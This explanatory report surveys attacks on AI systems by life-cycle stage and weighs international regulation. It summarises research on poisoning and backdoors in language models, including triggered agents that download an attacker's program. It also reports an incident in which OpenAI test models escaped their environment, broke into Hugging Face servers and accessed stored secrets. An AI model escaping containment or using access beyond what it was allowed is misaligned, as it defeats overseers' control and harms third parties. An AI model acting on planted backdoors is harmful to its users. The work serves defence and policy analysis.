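# Attacks on AI systems across the life cycle, and whether they call for international regulation of misuse

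## AI models, their life cycle and the two meanings of misuse

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes more from data than from rules a programmer wrote. A language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. Like other widely used software, AI models attract people who want to break them, steal them or turn them against someone else. One attacker might corrupt the data before the model exists, another might copy the finished model from a server, and a third might only type into a chat window. What each attacker needs, and who could stop them, depends on how developers build and deploy the model.

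### From raw data to a running model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides general-purpose AI development into six steps, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The steps often overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

Developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, then clean them by deleting duplicates and filtering out some of the harmful or private material. The next stage is pre-training. The model is a network of simple processing units, and every connection between two units has a strength, called its "weight". During pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows. When the prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little, and it repeats this process over billions or trillions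 of examples. For a leading model, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very long list of numbers, the weights, and anyone with the list and suitable hardware can run a copy of the model.

Pre-training produces a "base model", which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. It has also learned harmful abilities along with useful ones. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training process rewards the kind they prefer. Developers also use fine-tuning to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Those refusals, together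 with filters and checks on user accounts, are the model's safeguards.

The developer then decides how to let people use the model. A hosted service keeps the weights on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send queries through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to the model. The developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall it.

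Most people use AI models as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Many systems also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Companies also build agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line, so that they can carry out tasks with many steps and little supervision. These connections can make an attack much more harmful. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a piece of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database.

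Inference is the stage at which a model is used, when it computes an output from an input. The developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the system has fetched all reach the model as one stream of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this mixing of data and instructions, which lets an attacker who controls some of the data insert instructions.

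The process also loops from operation back to training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes systems whose developers use data from everyday operation for further fine-tuning. A malicious user's input may therefore end up in later training data.

### Three stages, and who can defend them

For NIST, Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks mainly into those on training and those on inference, once the model is in service. In attacks on training, the attacker controls some of the training data, the model's weights or the code. In attacks on inference, the attacker usually works through queries, or through a web page or document that the model will read.

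The line is sound, but for questions of law and policy it leaves an awkward gap. A thief who breaks into a server and copies the weights falls outside the taxonomy, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI to ordinary cybersecurity. Yet theft of the weights may be the most consequential thing that can happen to a model with strong safeguards. It is better to split the second half in two, and to use three terms:

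- The **training stage** is the period in which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning.
- The **deployment stage** covers the release, storage and hosting of a trained model and its integration into products.
- The **inference stage** is the moment at which a running model receives an input and produces an output.

The main reason for separating deployment from inference is that different people can defend them, with different tools. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, places weight protection, access controls and hardened APIs in a "deploy" phase, and input checks and continuous monitoring in an "operate" phase. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) separates serving a model from inference on similar grounds. Attacks on the serving infrastructure exhaust its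 resources or tamper with its configuration, whereas attacks on inference manipulate the input and output text.

| Stage | What an attacker needs | Who can defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A way to get material into the training data, or access to the training code or staff | Data suppliers and the developer |
| Deployment | Access to the stored weights, to a site that distributes models, or to the software around the model | The developer, the cloud host, the distribution site and the company that builds the product |
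| Inference | An account, or control of something the model will read | Whoever runs the model |

The last cell is harder to apply to open-weight models. The company that runs a hosted service can watch for abuse and close accounts, but whoever runs an open-weight model may be the attacker.

When someone downloads open weights and fine-tunes the safeguards away, it makes more sense to treat the attack as a deployment problem, even though they are technically training a model. The release made the attack possible, and the original developer can no longer control what is done with the model.

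Three stages are fewer than is usual in the field. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use eight, and warn that a word like "poisoning" means little unless one knows whether the attacker has tampered with pre-training data, a database that the model consults, or an agent's memory. Batzolis and colleagues use 32, and criticise NIST for treating everything before release as a single training phase. They give the example of fine-tuning, where the people who write sample answers can corrupt the supervised step, but only those who rank answers, or train the program that scores them, can corrupt the later step that teaches human preferences. A defence against the first attack does little against the second. They based their scheme on earlier literature rather than incident data, so nobody yet knows how much the extra detail helps in practice. An engineer securing a particular product probably wants that detail,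 but three stages are enough to work out which government could act against an attack, since that depends mostly on who holds the data, who holds the weights and who runs the service.

### What attackers want

The stage of an attack gives little indication of its purpose. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals of attacks on systems that generate text, images or other content.

Disrupting availability means stopping other people from using a system promptly. For example, an attacker could flood a pharmacy's chatbot with inputs designed to consume as much computation as possible, until customers get no answers.

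An attacker who violates a system's integrity makes it behave wrongly in a way that suits the attacker. In a textbook case, vision systems have misclassified a stop sign as a speed limit sign because its image had been altered.

Compromising privacy means extracting information that should have stayed confidential, such as training data, the model's weights, or documents the model can consult. Even a small leak can do damage. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was among them learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

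The remaining goal is enabling misuse. The attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system, typically to harm somebody else. For example, a fraudster might get a chatbot to write a scam letter that it would normally refuse to write. NIST's scheme for predictive systems, such as those that classify images or score loan applications, has no such category. NIST added it for generative AI, whose range of abilities gives developers a reason to restrict what users can do.

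Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that sorting attacks by goal makes the taxonomy repetitive. Model poisoning, which means tampering with a model's weights, has three identification numbers, and some entries describe the same attack from the standpoint of different goals. They prefer to sort by technique, which gives them eleven types. Their complaint is fair for anyone looking up a defence, but lawmakers have reason to care about goals, because the goal largely determines who gets hurt. The victims of attacks on availability, integrity or privacy usually include the system's owner or its users, so the owner has a commercial reason to prevent such attacks. When the goal is misuse, the user is the attacker and the victim may be a stranger who has never used the system. The owner's incentive to protect that stranger is weaker and depends more on law, reputation and conscience.

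### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

People sometimes use "misuse" to mean attacks on an AI system and sometimes to mean attacks carried out with one. Official vocabulary has begun to separate the two. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), uses the heading "Secure" for protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Thwart" for resisting AI-enabled cyberattacks, and "Defend" for using AI in cyber defence. From here on, "misuse" means only the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm.

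The separation isn't complete, and NIST itself describes the draft's areas as overlapping. The clearest case in which a model is both target and tool is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A jailbreak attacks the model by defeating those safeguards, but the jailbreaker rarely cares about the model and wants to use the forbidden output. Prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, uses some of the same techniques but often has a different victim. In the examples Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give, data theft and the misuse of an agent's tools, the victim can be the legitimate user.

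Each kind of attack also occurs without the other. Someone who tricks a vision system into misreading a stop sign is attacking an AI system but not using AI as a weapon. A swindler can ask a model for a polite letter about an overdue invoice and send it to a thousand people who owe nothing. No safeguard has failed, because the request looks the same as an honest one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by breaking a request into smaller steps. Better defences against jailbreaks would therefore reduce misuse without ending it, even if every developer adopted them.

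Misuse covers a wide range of harms. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, examines five areas: fraud and other crime, damage to democracy and to trust within a society, human rights abuses, attacks on essential services such as power and water, and conflict between states. These pose different problems for a legal system. Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, and most governments want less of it. In human rights abuses and interstate conflict, however, the malicious actor may be a government, which its own laws restrain only weakly.

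### Four levels of international regulation

"International regulation" of misuse can mean anything from a shared checklist to a corps of inspectors. It can be divided into four levels, each requiring more from participating states than the last.

Voluntary standards are the lowest level. They include NIST's taxonomy, which states that it has no force of law, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, though organisations can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that risk management remains largely voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into legal duties.

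Coordinated national laws go further. Each state passes and enforces its own rules but agrees with others on what they should contain, such as a common list of offences or a duty to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes beyond coordination, because one law binds all member states. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for practices the Act prohibits outright, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. But the EU has its own legislature and courts, so few other groups of countries could copy the arrangement.

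A treaty banning certain uses of AI would commit states to avoid those uses themselves and to forbid them at home. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 works roughly like this. It prohibits biological weapons but has no inspectorate, so compliance depends largely on each state's good faith and on what other states can find out.

The most demanding level of international regulation is a treaty with an inspecting body. For example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks what states declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention and sends inspectors to sites. An equivalent body for AI would need something to inspect, but an AI model is a list of numbers, which is much easier to hide than a chemical plant.

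A rule's legal force matters less if the rule applies at the wrong stage of the life cycle. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from NIST's risk management framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 by the stage they affect. Eleven concern data and model development, and ten of those shape decisions, such as which data to use. All 22 that apply from around the time of release onwards instead require evidence, such as documentation, logs and incident reports. Regulators therefore get most of their information after the choices that matter most for security have already shaped the model's weights. Other analysts might classify some provisions differently, and Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting involves judgement. But they also identify a practical problem that doesn't depend on the exact count, which is that the company deploying a model takes on much of the responsibility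 for it but typically can't see how the developer made it.

A national regulator can at least question both companies when they are in its country, but it may have no power to question a developer abroad. It may also lack power over weights on a foreign server, or a fraudster running a downloaded model from a third country. A government can still require companies on its territory to guard their weights, and prosecute residents who use a chatbot to defraud their neighbours, without another country's permission. The case for international rules therefore depends on the stages and harms for which national action falls short, rather than on the broader question of whether AI is dangerous.

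## Attacks during training: poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Data poisoning works because a training algorithm treats an attacker's examples like any others. Someone who can add text, images or labels to the training data can change what a model learns without breaking into the developer's computers. An attacker can also tamper with a model that other people will build on, for example by publishing a doctored copy of it.

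Suppose a few hundred training documents contain an odd phrase followed by nonsense. Each time the training algorithm processes one of them, it adjusts the model's weights to make nonsense slightly more likely after that phrase. The phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other document counteracts this effect. The finished model writes nonsense whenever its input contains the phrase and otherwise writes normally. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

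Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor. Developers usually test a model by asking it questions and scoring the answers. If none of the questions contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor can score as well as one without. To expose the backdoor, testers would have to guess the trigger, and they can't simply find it by inspecting the model's weights.

### Four kinds of poisoning

The crudest poisoning attacks make a model less accurate overall. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from legitimate emails, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Developers can usually catch such attacks because the drop in accuracy is easy to see.

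Targeted poisoning changes a model's response to a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. For example, it can make a virus scanner let through one particular malicious file. Accuracy on other inputs barely changes, so average scores are little help in detecting the attack. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor gives attackers more freedom, because they can later add the trigger to almost any input. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the pictures used to train an image classifier and changed those pictures' labels. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into the category the researchers had chosen.

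In a supply-chain attack, the attacker poisons a model and relies on other people to spread it. Few organisations train a large model from scratch, and many instead download an open-weight model and fine-tune it or attach an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who publish a backdoored adapter without ever touching the victim's training process. More simply, a model file can carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads the file, as *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) explains. Security software may recognise malware, but a learned backdoor consists only of weights and contains no malicious code to find.

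### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That assumption was reassuring because larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more text to poison them.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model normally received about 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, per parameter, although some of the smaller models received half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times. The poison was meant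 to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text, and by the end of training the trigger raised the score by more than 200.

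The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. A table shows how far this share is from the older assumption.

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
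| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, the 0.1% assumption overstated the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs by a factor of about 620. A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which offsets the dilution of the poison in more clean text. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset offers more places to plant poisoned documents while the number required hardly changes.

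They also tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters instead of training one from scratch. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. When they continued training on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. It weakened at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no firm conclusion about why.

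The fine-tuning experiments involved a more worrying behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse such requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

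The pre-training backdoors produced only gibberish or a change of language, and even the largest model was far smaller than a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. The figure of 250 poisoned documents therefore applies to simple behaviours in fairly small models, and doesn't establish how many an attacker would need to corrupt a frontier model.

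### From planted text to a working attack

An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text planted in the public comment sections of websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and broke the attacker's problem into three steps:

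- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- 5.5% of the pages that got this far survived filtering for language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try to poison roughly 190,000, which is too many to do by hand but feasible with automated posting. Text planted in online advertisements almost never reaches the final data, because the crawler's copy of a page doesn't contain the advertisement.

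The estimate is rough because Graf and colleagues inserted comments into archived copies rather than live sites, so they couldn't measure how well websites block automated posting, and they tested only one published filtering system. The planted comments were also short, about 38 words on average, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments ran to 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may have much less effect than 250 documents.

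Graf and colleagues then trained small models on poisoned data that favoured one company over a rival. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company to 71.5%, compared with 52.5% in a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data almost closed the gap, leaving the preference at 54.0% in the poisoned model and 51.3% in the clean one. About 40% of the effect survived fine-tuning in the smallest model, but less than 15% did in the two largest, which suggests that the danger shrinks as models get larger.

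By contrast, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found that a backdoor planted in pretraining survived all later training on clean data. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through a command line. When the trigger appeared, the agent could still issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

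One of the triggers was ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after the model's release. It worked on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the chance on any single try was lower. A rarer trigger, hidden in material attached to the task, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pre-training, the poisoned models' average score on general tests was also within one percentage point of the clean models', so a developer relying only on such tests would have had no reason for suspicion.

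The opposite effects of model size on the two attacks may arise because ordinary fine-tuning removes a mild preference between two companies but never contradicts a specific rule about what to do when a certain text appears. The two experiments also used different model sizes and different measures of success. Li and colleagues ran several published fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that success varied a great deal between models and did not rise steadily with size. One type of backdoor that earlier researchers had reported as nearly perfect in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. None of these results supports a confident prediction about a frontier model.

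The amount of poison matters too. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, 0.1% of the data was 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack worked on just 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. That was a single run with the weaker trigger, but it suggests that getting a model to take harmful actions requires more poison than getting it to produce gibberish. Still, a 1.4% success rate may be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the agent.

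### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases where adding clean data created a backdoor (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026).

In their main experiment, they instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German at all. The requests for these lists all included a particular name, the trigger. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for requests without the name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of the prompts that contained the name, and to none of the others. (How a list of numbers can carry a language preference is a puzzle of its own. Earlier work found that it happens only when the two models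 start from the same weights.)

The effect also occurs outside number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tests, each paired with an instruction to care only about passing. After training on those examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions with the same instruction were harmful or otherwise misaligned, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning. The figure rose to 15.7% when cheating examples made up only a fifth of the training set and clean examples the rest. The researchers also found that adding correctly labelled images to a small image classifier's training set raised its rate of triggered errors from 9.8% to 60.5%.

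Their explanation is that the poisoned examples on their own are ambiguous. The task and the trigger always appear together, and training tends to link the unwanted trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the trait, rule that link out and leave the trigger as the only candidate. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

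L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean examples, and q ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and adding more of it does not change L. This matches the German experiment, where general instruction data alone failed to bring out the backdoor.

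The results from Clarke and colleagues show that a batch of data can pass a test on its own and still be unsafe. A company might buy a batch, fine-tune a test model on it, find nothing wrong and approve it, only for a backdoor to appear once engineers mix it with the rest of the training data. Apart from the image classifier, the researchers tested only two small models, and only in fine-tuning, so nobody knows how often this would happen in a frontier model's pre-training.

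### Filtering, rewriting and limiting the damage

Vassilev and colleagues report that filtering poisoned data out of a training set works better when the poison makes up a fairly large part of the data, and less well when the attack is stealthy. Hu and colleagues' stronger poison read like ordinary prose, so a filter has little to detect. Because so few poisoned documents can be enough, the filter would have to find nearly all of them. Graf and colleagues suggest considering where text comes from as well as what it contains. Developers could remove comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page over time and treat recent additions with suspicion.

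A more thorough approach is to rewrite the data before training. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example, using similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five backdoor attacks and four models of up to 8 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples reduced it to 40.2%, and the best of the older defences they compared reduced it to 49.0%. In a timing test, the method added 38.5% to the total running time. The improvement is large and the extra time is tolerable, but attacks that still succeed almost a third of the time remain a serious threat.

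Rewriting is also weak against false or slanted claims, because a good rewrite preserves meaning. When Graf and colleagues rewrote pre-training data, they removed gibberish and similar poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims remained.

Other defences alter the training process. Some require the developer to know what behaviour the attacker wants, which is rarely realistic. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need this knowledge. However, any single measure is likely to leave gaps. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

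Developers can also limit the damage a backdoored agent can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, giving agents as few permissions as possible and asking a person to approve risky steps. These precautions don't depend on finding the trigger, because this kind of backdoor does harm only when the agent acts. They offer less protection against a chatbot that quietly recommends one company's products.

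### Laboratory evidence and real incidents

Almost everything above comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. Malicious poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, but the best-documented cases involve older systems. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their other malicious messages through. In a third case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one family of ransomware to a file-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, to misclassify that family.

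All three systems kept learning from new material after release, so attackers could supply harmful material to them directly. Poisoning a large language model's pre-training data is slower and less certain, because the attacker must plant text long before release and hope that the developer collects it. None of the three incidents involved a hidden backdoor in a large language model.

Supply-chain incidents are more recent, but they too mostly involve conventional malware. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, in early 2024, and that others exploiting the same weakness were still appearing a year later. These attacks relied on code inside the model files and did not require poisoned training data. Learned backdoors are cheap to make, though. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan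 University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Her attack was a test, as was the work on agents described above. Microsoft's security researchers consider the threat to coding agents serious enough to warn customers about it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can cause an attacker's code to run.

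Activists also want to corrupt the data behind ChatGPT and Gemini, as TechRadar reports in *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI gained 46,000 followers within months of its creation in January 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews describes one success, in which a DuckDuckGo AI search summary falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can repeat a false web page it has just retrieved, so this is not evidence that anyone altered a model's weights.

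The public record therefore indicates that the threat to large language models is real but mostly unrealised. It gives little reason to be confident that their training data is clean, because a well-made backdoor leaves test scores unchanged and may stay unused for years.

### Who can defend, and in which country

Several parties handle a web page before a model is trained on it. The site's owner decides whether strangers can post on it, and can require accounts, limit the rate of posting and remove suspicious comments. The crawler's operator decides which parts of the page to keep. The model's developer chooses the sources and the filters. Developers are best placed to prevent poisoning, because they handle all the training data, and no site owner can tell which pages will end up in it. Developers also hire the outside contractors who write fine-tuning examples.

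A company that builds on somebody else's model has fewer options. Smith and Ingram advise checking the model's digital signature, scanning its files and testing it in an isolated environment before using it. A signature proves that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, but does not show whether the training data was poisoned.

Some of the data almost certainly comes from abroad, because a web crawl collects pages from many countries, and someone in one country can post a comment on a site in another. In Graf and colleagues' figures, about 60% of the pages with comments that passed the first set of filters then failed a filter designed to keep English text. This is only a rough guide to the mixture, since language is an imperfect guide to location, and we can't tell from it how much of a given model's data is foreign. Graf and colleagues also warn that poison can more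 easily saturate the smaller supply of text in less widely used languages, which puts developers who work in those languages at greater risk.

A developer can filter or rewrite a page from any country without foreign cooperation, and the developer's own government can legally require it to do so. Catching the person who planted the text is harder if that person lives abroad. Checking an imported model is also harder, because its training data may stay abroad with the developer.

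## Attacks on deployed models: theft, tampering and removed safeguards

Poisoning has to happen before training ends. After that, the developer must also protect the trained model, a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and that anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. Whoever has the copy pays only for the chips to run it, not for training.

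The developer also cannot monitor how the copy is used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which malicious actors tried to use its Claude models for purposes such as cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic could disrupt them because Claude is a hosted service. If the same people had run the weights on their own server, Anthropic would have had no queries to examine and no accounts to close.

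The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer detect misuse, repair safeguards as weaknesses emerge, decide who has access or withdraw the model. The loss is permanent, because other people can keep and redistribute their copies. A developer also loses this control over a stolen copy, and may not know the copy exists.

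An attacker who wants to exploit a finished model can steal its weights, tamper with software that other people will download, use somebody else's access to a hosted service, or strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. (A rival can also imitate a model by training on its answers, but that is an attack through queries.)

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model for free, without the filters and account checks that run on the developer's servers, and can train it to stop refusing requests. The thief can also search the copy at leisure for inputs that defeat its safeguards, then try them on the original.

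Only the developer and its cloud host can prevent this, and they have to guard against their own staff as well as outsiders. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack the security of model weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. They proposed five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most capable states. They also recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. RAND's life-cycle guide calls for access control, secure storage and logging in every phase from design to operation, because a gap in one phase can undermine the rest.

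Model weights are hard to protect well because they have to stay accessible. Servers must load them to answer customers, and researchers need them to build the next version.

Three incidents in 2026 give a partial picture of how secure the leading developers are. On October 9, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The device was plugged into the back of a television, according to an Associated Press report on the criminal complaint (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Office cameras had recorded the engineer, who was not authorized to enter the room, near it about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

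OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that this person had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The complaint contains no explanation of what the recordings were for. A microphone can't copy weights, but it might pick up research ideas or details that would help with a later theft. The case illustrates why security staff worry about insiders, who have a legitimate reason to be in the building.

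In the same month, a security startup called Cathedral announced that it had got into Anthropic's business systems. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic used and, in less than 12 hours, reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said that nobody had accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

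Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into the company's own software and given up. If so, Anthropic's own defences held and the weak point was a product it had bought. That is only partly reassuring, because although salary records are much less sensitive than model weights, internal messages can help an attacker impersonate a colleague or work out who has access to what.

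The remaining incident had no malicious actor behind it. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and access keys, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). A human intruder would want the same things, so the incident is a bad sign for the company's internal security.

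None of the three incidents is known to have exposed a model's weights. As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is limited evidence that none has occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a developer might not notice. A developer that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a state that had stolen a model would probably use it discreetly. The assurances about OpenAI's and Anthropic's weights also come from the companies themselves.

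### Tampering with what other people download

Poisoned adapters and infected model files give an attacker a foothold in every organisation that installs them, and the same approach works with ordinary code libraries. ITPro's *The risks of open source AI models* quotes a warning that sabotaged code can spread further when programmers build it into other applications.

A site that distributes models is an attractive target, because somebody who could replace its popular models could infect a great many users at once. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models ran code on 41 of the site's production servers. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reports that a model under test had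 acted on its own, and the site's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented". The incident doesn't count as misuse, since no person set out to harm Hugging Face, but it suggests what a malicious actor with similar tools might reach.

Tampered software also played a part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. According to the exchange's initial findings, the operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, and eventually stole the money through a third engineer's computer.

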